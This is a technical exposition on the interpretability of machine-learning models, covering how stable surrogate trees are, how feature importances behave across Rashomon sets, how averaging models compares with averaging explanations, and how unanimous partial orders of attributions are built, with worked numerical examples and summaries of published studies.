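The teachers in these experiments were random forests, but the split test works with any model that can label new inputs, including a neural network. S-LIME, a method that Zhengze Zhou, Hooker and Fei Wang published in 2021, applies a similar test to LIME. LIME explains one prediction by perturbing the input, recording the model's outputs and fitting a sparse linear surrogate to them. Its choice of features can change from run to run. S-LIME adds features to the surrogate one at a time, and keeps generating perturbed inputs until a fresh batch would probably lead to the same choice.

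Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, measure a split's stability by how often each feature gives the best split across repeated samples, and how widely the cut-off value varies when a given feature does. At each node, their algorithm typically draws 100 fresh samples, finds the best split on each, and uses the most frequent result. In a simulation with a random forest as the teacher, the same feature came out best every time at eight of nine splits and 97 per cent of the time at the ninth. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, they use it only for the few splits near the top that people will read, and grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way.

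Lu and Lee also prove that the chosen split converges to the best one as the sample grows, if there is a single best split. If several are exactly tied, the choice keeps switching between them no matter how much data the analyst generates. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation and recommend running the search many times to detect it.

### Stability and equally good alternatives

Resampling measures how reliably a procedure repeats its choice, not how well the rejected alternatives would have fitted. With unlimited data, a procedure can make the same choice in every resample even when a rejected alternative fits almost as well.

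Suppose a network returns "yes" only when conditions A and B both hold. A tree can match it exactly by testing either condition first. If A holds for 50 per cent of inputs and B, independently, for 51 per cent, the Gini index is 0.2499 after a first split on A and 0.255 after a first split on B, so A is slightly better. On a given sample, the algorithm starts with whichever condition holds less often there. It starts with A about two-thirds of the time with 1,000 inputs, about 92 per cent of the time with 10,000, and practically always with 100,000.

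An analyst who keeps adding data until the split is stable will therefore report a tree that tests A first. That result is reproducible, but the order depends on how common the two conditions are and how the algorithm ranks splits. The network might evaluate B first, or both at once. The tree that starts with B also has zero mismatch, so it belongs to the set of equally faithful surrogates at any tolerance. If A and B were equally common, the first split would keep switching between them, even though the network's logic would be the same.

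The experiments in *Approximation Trees* show the same thing with real data. The single-sample trees nearly all differed from one another on most of the datasets, but they agreed with the forests about as often as the stabilised trees did, at around 80 per cent or higher for both. Adaptive sampling made the procedure settle on one tree or a handful, but it did not make the other trees less faithful.

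Zhou, Zhou and Hooker make the more limited claim that a tree meant to explain something about the teacher must give a reproducible explanation. That seems right, because if a split changes with the random seed, it is hard to argue that it reveals anything about the network. But reproducibility is only a minimum requirement. Instability on a very large sample is good evidence that close rivals exist, but stability does little to rule them out. The gap in fit between the winner and the runner-up is more informative, and the test already computes it. An analyst could report it next to the selection share, though a small gap at one node does not show how well the finished trees compare.

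### Correlated features and vote splitting

Resampling can also exclude features that matter. When several features carry nearly the same information, the base procedure may select a different one each time, so none is selected often enough to reach the threshold.

Suppose the procedure in the two-input example may keep only one input. Either input alone fits equally well, so the procedure selects each on about half of all fresh samples. At any threshold above 0.5, the stable set is therefore likely to be empty, even though the network depends on both inputs. If the network's weights were 1.01 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 1, and the inputs were jointly normal, the procedure would select x₁ about 68 per cent of the time with samples of 100 points, 93 per cent with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000. The analyst would then report x₁ as stable and leave out x₂, even though the network weights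 the two almost equally.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analyse vote splitting when an important variable is not observed directly but the data contain several equally good proxies, each equal to that variable plus a little noise. For a simple case with two proxies and a less important feature that is observed directly, they prove that, with high probability, the lasso selects one of the proxies first and then the less important feature before the other proxy. Each proxy is equally likely to come first. If the lasso selects two features in each run, it therefore selects each proxy in about half the runs and the less important feature in nearly all of them.

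They also simulated 200 observations of 100 features. Ten features were proxies that had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any proxy would have been a better predictor than any of the other 90 features, but many of the weaker features had higher selection shares. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted new data worse than the lasso alone.

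Cluster stability selection instead records how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group of correlated features. The analyst specifies the groups in advance or estimates them from the data. If a group passes the threshold, the analyst can replace its members with a weighted average, for example using weights based on how often the lasso selected each one. Faletto and Bien prove that the method has guarantees analogous to those of Meinshausen and Bühlmann and of Shah and Samworth. In the two-input example, the pair {x₁, x₂} would have a share of 100 per cent.

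However, the group's share does not show how the network uses each member. A network that used only x₁ would also give the pair a share of 100 per cent, but x₁ would win every time if the sample were large enough, so an analyst should report the individual shares as well. The groups should be narrow enough for a high share to be informative, but not so narrow that the votes split again.

### Resampling the whole Rashomon set

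All of these methods keep one winner from each sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and colleagues instead keep every good model. They draw bootstrap samples (samples drawn with replacement, each the same size as the original data), find the Rashomon set for each one, and calculate a feature's importance in every model in each set. For any value k, the distribution gives the share of models in which the importance is at most k, averaged over the bootstrap samples. An analyst can read off an average importance, an interquartile range or an interval that contains most of the distribution. The method works with almost any measure of importance.

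The method responds to a weakness in model class reliance, the range that Fisher and colleagues report. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* shows that both the size of the Rashomon set and the ends of this range can vary considerably between bootstrap samples. A range computed once can therefore be unstable even though it covers every good model. Rudin and colleagues note that replacing a single observation may change an importance estimate, and they consider the combined distribution much more stable. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* later adds a correction for missing variables, which is unnecessary when the analyst knows all of a network's inputs.

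The example with A and B shows most clearly why it helps to cover the whole set of surrogates. Both trees match the network exactly, so both are in the set for every sample. The share of trees that test A first therefore does not approach 100 per cent as the sample grows. If only these two trees qualify, the share stays at one half, and the analyst can see that fidelity does not determine the order.

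When labelling takes little effort, the resampling part of the method matters less, because almost all of the spread comes from differences between surrogates in the set. In the two-input example at a tolerance of 1 per cent, if every point in the ellipse counts equally, half of the surrogates have a weight on x₁ between about 0.82 and 1.18, while the full range is 0.55 to 1.45.

That narrower interval depends on how the analyst counts models. Describing the same linear surrogates with different parameters could change which ones fall in the middle half. With trees, a rule that can be written in many equivalent ways appears in the set many times, so the features it uses have more influence on the distribution. The share of surrogates with a given property is therefore not the probability that the network has it. The smallest and largest weights stay the same however often each surrogate is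 counted.

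## Averaging surrogates and averaging explanations

An analyst who has to present a single explanation can combine the faithful surrogates instead of choosing one. Let g₁, …, g_B be the surrogates and φ(g), as before, an explanatory quantity such as a feature's importance. The analyst can average the surrogates' outputs to form a new model, ḡ(x) = (1/B) Σ g_b(x), and explain that model, which gives φ(ḡ). Or the analyst can explain each surrogate and average the explanations, which gives (1/B) Σ φ(g_b).

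### Two orders of averaging

Explaining the average of several surrogates gives the same result as averaging their explanations if the attribution is linear in the model, meaning that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients are linear in this way. The method follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x, averages the model's slope with respect to feature j along the line, and multiplies the result by xⱼ − x′ⱼ. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two procedures give identical attributions here, because the slope of an average of models is the average of their slopes. Shapley values of a model's output are also linear, and Laberge and colleagues restrict their work to linear attributions.

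Importances based on loss can depend on the order, because a loss such as squared error is not linear in the model's output. Paillard and colleagues focus on leave-one-covariate-out importance, the increase in loss when the analyst refits the model without the feature. The table shows this measure and three others for x₁ in the two-input example, where the network computes x₁ + x₂ and the surrogates have weights (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4). The two surrogates average to the network's own function.

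| Measure for x₁ | Surrogate (1.4, 0.6) | Surrogate (0.6, 1.4) | Mean of the two values | Value for the average surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rise in mismatch, conditional scrambling | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rise in mismatch, ordinary scrambling | 3.81 | 0.77 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Rise in mismatch, refitting without x₁ | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.190 |

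Without x₁, the best surrogate is 1.9x₂, which has a mismatch of 0.19. Each of the two original surrogates already has a mismatch of 0.032, so the rise is only 0.158 for each, and averaging the two rises still gives 0.158. The average surrogate has zero mismatch, so its rise is the full 0.19.

Ordinary scrambling makes the surrogates disagree much more, which inflates the mean of the separate values by 14 per cent. Conditional scrambling doesn't change how much they disagree, so the effect cancels.

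### Why averaging models can reduce the error

Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models. They start from a fitted model's excess risk E, which is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function could achieve. Part of it is approximation error, which arises because the model class cannot represent the best function. Finite training data add estimation error, and random choices in training, such as the initial weights, add optimisation error. For leave-one-covariate-out importance they show that

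estimated importance − true importance = E₋ⱼ − E + O(n^(−1/2)),

where E₋ⱼ is the excess risk of the model refitted without feature j, and the last term is the noise from a test set of about n cases. Earlier theory assumed that the excess risk vanishes faster than this noise. Paillard and colleagues argue that neural networks and random forests with many inputs learn too slowly for that.

Averaging the importances of B models can reduce the noise, but it leaves the excess risk at the members' average. Averaging the models themselves reduces it. By Jensen's inequality, the average model's excess risk is at most the members' average for any convex loss. With squared loss, the reduction equals the average squared distance between the members' outputs and their mean. In the two-input example, this distance is 0.032, the same as each surrogate's mismatch, so averaging removes all the error.

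They also derive the size of the gain with squared loss. If the outputs of B models have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging the models multiplies the error in importance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B, apart from test noise. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. This factor applies only to the part of the error that comes from variance, because averaging leaves the models' shared bias unchanged and the proof drops the difference in bias between the full and the refitted models. The proof also uses Jensen's inequality to bound E and E₋ⱼ separately, but the error depends on their difference, which could grow even as both of them shrink. Whether averaging the models helps in practice is partly an empirical question.

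Paillard and colleagues compared averaging models with averaging their feature importances on three synthetic functions, each with 20 features and noise as strong as the signal. They trained small neural networks and random forests, repeated each comparison with 100 random seeds, and treated importances estimated from 100,000 cases as the true values. For leave-one-covariate-out importance and a Shapley-based measure of loss called SAGE, averaging the models gave a smaller error and generally separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the importances sometimes gave lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this. For conditional and ordinary scrambling, the choice made little difference. The features in these benchmarks were independent or had a correlation of 0.3, well below the 0.9 in the two-input example.

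They then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations, and trained ten boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples with different settings. The average model reached an R² of 0.62, compared with a mean of 0.54 for the individual models. Both orders of averaging identified known markers of body fat such as leptin. Two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, had clear importance in the average model, but their error bars largely overlapped zero when the researchers averaged the individual models' importances.

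Nobody knows the true ranking of these proteins, so the evidence for the result comes from existing biological knowledge. The comparison may also make model averaging look better than it is. The ten models' learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the gap between 0.54 and 0.62 suggests that some of them predicted poorly. Averaging importances over a Rashomon set, which excludes poor models, would be a stronger baseline.

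### Averaging when the target is a network

Paillard and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, so their "true importance" is defined for the best possible predictor of the outcome. For surrogates, the network's own function replaces that predictor, and the mismatch between surrogate and network replaces the excess risk. Jensen's inequality still applies, so if every surrogate has a mismatch of at most ε, their average does too.

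However, much of the benefit disappears with unlimited generated inputs, because both the test noise and the estimation error shrink towards zero. For linear surrogates, averaging evenly over the whole ellipsoid then returns w*, the single best fit, which least squares finds directly. Averaging also loses the information about the alternatives.

An average of 100 trees may match the network better than any single tree does, but it is seldom a small tree, and few people could read it as an account of how the network produces its output. An analyst who needs only importances may not need surrogates, because anyone who can query the network can scramble its inputs and measure the effect directly. Leave-one-covariate-out importance instead measures how hard an input is to replace, and a network may rely heavily on an input that is easy to replace. In the two-input example, x₁ gets only 0.19,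 or 5 per cent of the output variance, because x₂ can replace most of what x₁ contributes.

Averaging can also combine attributions from several methods applied to one network. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted mean of the attributions for a single prediction. Its quality measures are based on squared error, so lower scores are better. The mean's score equals the weighted average of the methods' scores minus a term for how much the methods differ, so it is never worse than that average.

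The plain mean can still be worse than the best method it averages. On the image classifier VGG16, its sensitivity to small input changes was 0.596, against 0.515 for guided backpropagation, one of its components. A weighted mean, with weights chosen to reduce sensitivity, scored 0.424. Low sensitivity is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since an attribution that never changed would score zero.

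### Aggregates that misdescribe the surrogates

An average can describe something that no surrogate does. Suppose the network's output is x₁ alone, the inputs again have a correlation of 0.9, and each surrogate may use only one input. At a tolerance of 20 per cent of the output variance, the surrogates x₁ and 0.9x₂ both pass, with an R² of 1 and 0.81. Their average, 0.5x₁ + 0.45x₂, gives the two inputs nearly equal weight, although neither the network nor either surrogate uses both. A fidelity check would do little to reveal this, because the average has an R² of about 0.95.

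Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose the network again computes x₁ + x₂, but the inputs now have a correlation of 0.98. The surrogate x₁ + x₂ has an R² of 1, and the surrogate 3x₁ − x₂ has an R² of about 0.96. Their weights on x₂ are +1 and −1, so the average weight is zero and x₂ looks irrelevant, although the network gives it the same weight as x₁. The average surrogate, 2x₁, has an R² of 0.99, which is higher than the second surrogate's. Averaging the absolute weights would show that x₂ matters, but not in which direction.

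Voting on rankings causes another problem. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9, and consider three surrogates:

| Surrogate weights | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| (0.8, 1.2, 1.0) | x₂, x₃, x₁ |
| (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) | x₃, x₁, x₂ |

Each of the three surrogates has an R² of about 0.999. x₁ ranks above x₂ in two of them, x₂ ranks above x₃ in two, and x₃ ranks above x₁ in two. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Averaging the weights or the ranks gives a three-way tie, which happens to be correct for this network.

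Majority votes on logically linked statements can also contradict each other. In the original two-input example, at a tolerance of 5 per cent, the surrogates (1, 1), (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.9) all pass. Two of the three use x₁, two use x₂, and only one uses both. A summary based on majorities would therefore state that the network uses x₁ and uses x₂, but doesn't use both.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) prove that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions can always produce consistent collective judgments if a group's members may hold any consistent combination of judgments on linked propositions. An analyst could take a majority vote across the surrogates only on whether each input matters and deduce the rest. In the example, the analyst would then report that the network uses both inputs, although only one surrogate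 in three does.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the contradiction does not arise when the pattern of members' individual judgments is suitably restricted. But high fidelity does not guarantee such a pattern, as the three surrogates in the example show.

### Five networks and a symmetric target

Laberge and colleagues show with a toy problem how averages can mislead about trained networks. They drew 1,000 inputs with four normally distributed features. Two of these, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.75, and the others were independent. The target was

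y = −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃,

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fourth feature, x₄, had no effect. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither the function nor the distribution of the inputs.

They trained five neural networks independently, each with hidden layers of 50, 20 and 10 units. The networks' root mean squared errors on test data were between 0.47 and 0.62, small compared with the target's standard deviation of 4.91. They then calculated Shapley attributions for each network's prediction at the point where all four features equal π/2. The true value there, without noise, is about 10.36, and the networks' predictions ranged from 9.05 to 10.05. Because the point is also symmetric in x₁ and x₂, an ideal explanation would rank them equally.

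Laberge and colleagues combined the attributions in two published ways. Shaikhina and colleagues (2021) explain the average model and report how much each attribution varies across the members. Schulz and colleagues (2021) average the features' ranks and report a consensus score from 0 to 1. Ranks in the table range from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest).

| Feature | Attribution in the average model | Variance across networks | Mean rank | Consensus score |
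|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4.65 | 0.46 | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| x₁ | 3.90 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Both methods put x₂ first. Four of the five networks also ranked x₂ above x₁. The fifth ranked x₁ higher and had a test error of 0.512, the second lowest of the five, so there was no reason to discount it. The average model had a lower error, 0.42, but still ranked the features in an order that the target does not support. That order correctly describes the average model, whose attributions do differ, but it would be a mistake to infer that x₂ matters more in the target.

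The uncertainty scores do not prevent this mistake. If each network were equally likely to favour x₁ or x₂, five networks would still split four to one or more unevenly 37.5 per cent of the time, so a consensus of 0.87 makes the order of x₁ and x₂ look more secure than it is. The variances, by contrast, obscure a point of agreement, because they are largest for x₁ and x₂ although all five networks ranked both above x₃. Laberge and colleagues respond by keeping only the orderings on which all good models agree, which here leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked.

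### Abstaining when models disagree

Another remedy is to give no answer when the majority is too small. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, do this for classification. They train n models that differ only in the random seed or in the omission of one training example. For each input, they count how many models predict each class and run a two-sided binomial test on the counts of the top two. The ensemble returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise.

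The method estimates the class that the training procedure produces most often for that input. Black and colleagues prove that the ensemble returns any other class with probability at most α. A small ensemble can meet this guarantee by always abstaining. At α = 0.05, five models always abstain, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. With two classes, at least nine of ten models must agree for the ensemble to answer, or at least fifteen of twenty.

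Black and colleagues tested this on seven datasets from finance, medicine and image classification. For each source of randomness, they trained 500 models per tabular dataset and 200 per image dataset, and drew ensembles from these pools. Single models trained with different random seeds gave conflicting predictions for 57 per cent of test cases in the German Credit data and 4 to 10 per cent in the other datasets. No two selective ensembles of ten or more models returned different classes for any test case. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29 per cent of the German Credit cases and 3 to 6 per cent elsewhere. With twenty models, these figures fell to 17 per cent and 1 to 4 per cent.

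The guarantee does not cover explanations. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can predict the same class for every input and still have completely different gradients except near the boundary between classes. In their experiments, German Credit models with different seeds shared on average only 27 per cent of their five most important features for the same case. Averaging the members' gradients made the attributions more consistent between ensembles, and abstaining helped further where the ensembles abstained often. But these attributions are averages, so if half the models use only x₁ and the other half only x₂, the attributions from large ensembles will consistently show that both matter, even though no model uses both.

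An analyst could instead apply the test to a statement such as "x₂ matters more than x₁". In the toy study, it would correctly abstain on the four-to-one split, but with five networks it would also abstain on x₁ and x₃, where all five agreed. With 1,000 networks, a split of 550 to 450 would pass with a p-value below 0.002. The test establishes which answer is more common, even if nearly half of the models give the opposite answer.

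### Majority summaries by language models

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) combines explanations written in words. Its method, RashomonLLM, uses three language-model agents. One writes rules that describe a labelled dataset, another uses the rules to predict outcomes, and a third revises the instructions for writing rules after mistakes. The method repeats this process with differently worded prompts, hiding a random 20 per cent of the features in each round, and produces 50 explanations by default.

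Further agents then summarise these explanations by breaking each one into separate claims, such as "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low" (churn means a customer leaving the bank). They match claims with the same meaning, count how many explanations contain each one, and keep those that appear in more than half. Unlike an average of numerical attributions, the summary can preserve conditions and non-linear effects. Li's explanations are meant to describe patterns in the population the data came from, so applying the method to a network would require replacing the outcomes with the network's outputs.

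Li objects to this summary based on the paper's own first theorem. Any explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong somewhere. Suppose the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least δ on average in some region, while the two losses differ by at most ε₀ overall. If a share λ of the cases shifts into that region, the explanation's loss then exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀. Li uses this result to argue against relying on a single explanation, but the majority summary is itself a single explanation.

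Li answers that the summary combines many independent, nearly optimal explanations. Adding more of them, Li argues, shrinks the region where the summary is wrong, so only a larger shift would reveal an error. Li adds that the claim of usefulness is about the original distribution, while the theorem is about failures after a shift, and reports separate robustness checks on shifted data.

The first answer depends on the explanations being independent. They come from the same language model and the same data, so they may share errors that voting cannot remove. Accuracy on the bank-churn data was 0.918 with 10 explanations, 0.921 with 50 and 0.920 with 200. This levelling-off suggests that 50 explanations are enough for a stable result, but mistakes shared by all the runs could also make the result stable. The second answer is sound but limited, since it implies that the summary, like any single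 explanation, can fail when the data shift.

Majority summaries can also contain contradictions. With the cyclic rankings described above, two of the three explanations support each comparison, so the summary would keep all three comparisons. A higher threshold can prevent this. If each of three claims appears in more than two-thirds of the explanations, fewer than a third omit any given claim, so at least one explanation contains all three. If that explanation is consistent, the three claims cannot contradict each other. By the same reasoning, a set of k claims is consistent if each has support above (k − 1)/k, which is 95 per cent for twenty claims. Only unanimity guarantees consistency for any number of claims.

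## Keeping only what every surrogate agrees on

A unanimous statement is true of every surrogate in the set. Laberge and colleagues build their explanations only from such statements. They ask whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, and whether one feature's attribution is larger in magnitude than another's. They keep an answer only if it is the same for every model in the Rashomon set. Their models predict labels, but the method also works for surrogates if the network's outputs replace the labels.

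### Checking every surrogate at once

The set usually contains infinitely many surrogates, so the analyst can't check them one by one. To test whether x₁ has a positive attribution in all of them, the analyst searches the set for the smallest attribution that x₁ receives. If that minimum is above zero, the claim holds for the whole set. Otherwise, the surrogate with that minimum is a counterexample.

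In the two-input example at a tolerance of 1 per cent, the smallest weight on x₁ is 0.55, so every surrogate gives x₁ a positive weight. But x₁ does not always have the larger weight, since w₁ − w₂ falls as low as −0.87, at the weights (0.56, 1.44).

Comparisons of importance use absolute values, so an attribution of −3 counts as larger than one of 2. Absolute values are not linear in the surrogate, but they become linear once the signs are fixed. If φ₁ is positive and φ₂ is negative in every surrogate, their sizes are φ₁ and −φ₂, and x₁ is always more important if φ₁ + φ₂ stays above zero. If φ₁ is always positive but φ₂ can have either sign, x₁ is always more important if φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₁ + φ₂ are both positive in every surrogate, which takes two optimisations to check.

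The search must find the true minimum or a lower bound on it. The analyst should also check that at least one surrogate meets the tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight for any to pass, every statement about "all surrogates" is trivially true, including statements that contradict each other.

### Partial orders and Hasse diagrams

If every surrogate assigns x₃ a smaller attribution than x₂, and x₂ a smaller one than x₁, then every surrogate also assigns x₃ a smaller attribution than x₁. Unlike the majority comparisons in the previous section, unanimous comparisons therefore cannot form a cycle. But some pairs may have no unanimous comparison. An ordering that allows such gaps is called a partial order, while a total order ranks every pair.

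A Hasse diagram is the standard way to draw a partial order. Each feature is a point, and a line runs upwards from a feature to a more important one. The diagram leaves out any line that the others already imply. To compare two features, the reader looks for a path that only goes up from one to the other. If there is no such path, the set of surrogates does not determine which feature is more important.

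In one example, a network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.3x₄, with all inputs standardised. x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The surrogates are linear, and the tolerance is 0.5 per cent of the output variance. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, each surrogate's attributions equal its weights, and all four are positive in every surrogate.

| Difference | Range over the set | Unanimous comparison |
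|---|---|---|
| w₁ − w₂ | 0.50 to 1.50 | x₁ above x₂ |
| w₁ − w₃ | 0.50 to 1.50 | x₁ above x₃ |
| w₁ − w₄ | 1.42 to 1.98 | x₁ above x₄ |
| w₂ − w₃ | −0.89 to 0.89 | none |
| w₂ − w₄ | 0.20 to 1.20 | x₂ above x₄ |
| w₃ − w₄ | 0.20 to 1.20 | x₃ above x₄ |

The Hasse diagram is a diamond with x₁ at the top, x₂ and x₃ side by side in the middle, and x₄ at the bottom. It shows five comparisons with four lines, because the path through x₂ or x₃ already places x₁ above x₄. The side-by-side placement of x₂ and x₃ does not mean they are equally important. The network weights them equally, but in the surrogates either weight can exceed the other by as much as 0.89.

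### Why averaged rankings contain every unanimous comparison

Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison in their partial order also holds in the rankings that earlier averaging methods produce. For example, if x₂ ranks below x₁ in every model, its mean rank must also be lower.

If each feature's attribution has the same sign in every model, the magnitude of its mean attribution equals the mean of its magnitudes. A feature whose attribution is smaller in magnitude than another's in every model therefore also has a smaller mean attribution in magnitude. This can fail when signs differ between models. Suppose one model gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1 and 1.1, and another gives 1 and −1.1. x₂ has the larger magnitude in both models, but its mean attribution is zero. When attributions are linear in the model, the average model's attributions equal the mean attributions, so the result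 also applies to explanations of the average model.

The proposition assumes that all the averaged models belong to the set. Its converse is false: in the five-network toy study, both averaging methods ranked x₂ above x₁ even though one network ranked them the other way. An averaged ranking therefore keeps the unanimous comparisons and adds others that at least one good model may contradict. In the diamond, any total order must place x₂ above x₃, place it below, or declare a tie, and the models in the set don't all agree on any of these.

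An averaged ranking always contains every comparison in the partial order, so agreement between the two is no extra evidence for a comparison.

### House prices, COMPAS scores and incomes

Laberge and colleagues apply the method to three kinds of model for which the optimisation is tractable. The first study uses additive spline models to predict the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features. These models fit a smooth curve for each feature and add the curves' values together. Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, so the prediction is linear in the weights even though the curves bend. With squared error, the good models again fill an ellipsoid, so the analyst can find the extremes of any linear attribution directly.

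Fifteen features form 105 pairs, so a complete explanation of one house's predicted price would give the sign of 15 attributions and compare the sizes of up to 105 pairs. The models in the set do not agree on all of these. A single fitted model gives one garage feature a negative attribution, and someone who saw only that model might conclude that the garage lowers the predicted price. Other models that fit about as well give the feature a positive attribution, so the method leaves its sign undecided. Larger houses tend to have larger garages, which may be why the models can shift weight between features and still fit about as well.

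The second study uses kernel ridge regression. A kernel model stores the training cases and predicts with a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to them, using one weight per training case. The "ridge" is a penalty on large weights. Unlike an additive model, a kernel model can represent interactions between features. Its prediction is still linear in the weights, and the optimisation is still over an ellipsoid.

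*Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, Laberge's doctoral thesis (2024), applies the method to criminal recidivism and includes a comparison of two individuals' COMPAS scores. The method suits such comparisons well because the difference between two predictions is linear in the weights, so one optimisation can establish whether every good model scores the first person higher. The analyst can then check which features contribute to that difference in every model.

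The third study predicts income with random forests. A forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so its attributions are averages of its trees' attributions. Laberge and colleagues grow a large collection of trees and consider all the forests that use at least m of them. With 100 trees and m = 90, there are about 19 trillion such forests. But the smallest attribution any of them gives a feature is just the average of the m smallest attributions from individual trees. Adding another tree to those m cannot lower the average, because its attribution is at least as large as theirs.

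Suppose five trees give a feature attributions of 3, 2, 1, 1 and −1. If a forest must use at least three trees, there are 16 possible forests, and the smallest average attribution is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. All 16 forests therefore give the feature a positive attribution, although one of the trees does not. If forests of two trees are also allowed, the smallest average is zero, so not every forest gives the feature a positive attribution.

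Agreement among these forests is easier to reach than among all accurate forests, because any two forests that each use at least 90 of the same 100 trees share at least 80. Forests with entirely different trees might also predict income well, but the result doesn't cover them.

The studies also differ in how much their conclusions depend on the attribution method. Laberge's thesis argues that when all explanation techniques agree, they coincide with the explanation of an additive model. Different techniques should therefore agree about the house-price models, and any remaining disagreement comes from the choice of model. Kernel models and forests can contain interactions, which techniques divide among the features differently, so a comparison that is unanimous under one technique might not be under another.

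### Deduction from unanimous statements

Anything that follows logically from statements true of every surrogate is also true of every surrogate. Logicians say that such statements are closed under deduction. An analyst can therefore combine any number of them without checking the result against the surrogates again. Statements that are each true of only a majority of surrogates lack this property, and can contradict each other when taken together.

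If we deduce conclusions only from a particular list of statements that every surrogate agrees on, we can still miss things the surrogates share. In the two-input example at 1 per cent, the separate ranges of the weights imply only that their sum lies between 1.10 and 2.90, when its true range is 1.80 to 2.20.

A statement of the form "A or B" can be unanimous even when neither A nor B is, because A may hold in some surrogates and B in the rest. Raising the tolerance in the two-input example to 6 per cent produces such a case.

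| Statement | Range over the set | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ is positive | w₁ from −0.10 to 2.10 | no |
| w₂ is positive | w₂ from −0.10 to 2.10 | no |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | sum from 1.51 to 2.49 | yes |
| w₁ or w₂ is positive | larger weight at least 0.76 | yes |

The weights (−0.10, 1.99) and (1.99, −0.10) both pass, so neither input has a settled sign. But the two weights sum to at least 1.51 in every passing surrogate, so at least one of them is always positive. A list of features with settled signs would be empty, and readers would miss that every surrogate depends strongly on the pair.

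A Hasse diagram can hide shared information in the same way. Suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, where x₃ is uncorrelated with the other two, and the tolerance is 3 per cent of the output variance. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive in every surrogate, but no two features are ranked in the same order by all of them, so the diagram is three unconnected points. Yet w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃ stays above 0.21, so the average of w₁ and w₂ is always larger than w₃. In every surrogate, x₃ is therefore less important than at least one of x₁ and x₂, though not always the same one.

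Analysts can check such a disjunction directly by finding the surrogate that minimizes the larger of w₁ − w₃ and w₂ − w₃. In this example the minimum is 0.11, which is above zero, so the disjunction holds throughout the set. For linear surrogates this minimum is still easy to find, because the larger of two linear functions is convex and any local minimum over the ellipsoid is therefore the global minimum.

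Treating x₁ and x₂ as one group makes the result easier to present. Their combined weight exceeds w₃ by between 1.0 and 2.0 in every surrogate, so a diagram showing the pair as a single point would place it above x₃. When inputs are correlated, what the surrogates share is often a claim about such a group or a disjunction. Trees can also share a disjunction. Suppose only two trees qualify as surrogates for the network that returns "yes" only when A and B both hold, and one tests A first while the other tests B first. They disagree about which input comes first, but "the tree tests A or B first" is true of both.

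Choosing which groups of features to examine is difficult because fifteen features form 32,767 non-empty groups, before counting comparisons between groups. Correlations among the inputs and the purpose of the analysis suggest some candidates.

### Whether one odd surrogate should have a veto

A unanimous statement must hold for every surrogate, so a single exception removes it. Critics can object that this gives too much influence to a few strange models. At 6 per cent in the two-input example, only about 1.5 per cent of the ellipse's area has a negative weight on x₁. The surrogates in that area all have an R² below 0.95, so they are among the worst that pass. Because of them, the analyst still can't report that x₁ has a positive weight, even though this is true of the network.

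Laberge and colleagues reply that any model within the tolerance is a good model by definition, so an analyst who has accepted that level of error cannot dismiss a model just because its explanation is inconvenient. Their five-network study also showed that the model that disagrees with the rest is not always a marginal one.

The reply works against anyone who accepts the tolerance and then removes models based on their attributions, but it doesn't show that the tolerance was sensible. An analyst who considers an R² of 0.94 too low can tighten the tolerance, which excludes every surrogate that fits that poorly, whatever its weight on x₁. With a tolerance of 4 per cent, both weights in the example are positive in every remaining surrogate. The analyst should have a reason for the change other than wanting to keep a particular claim.

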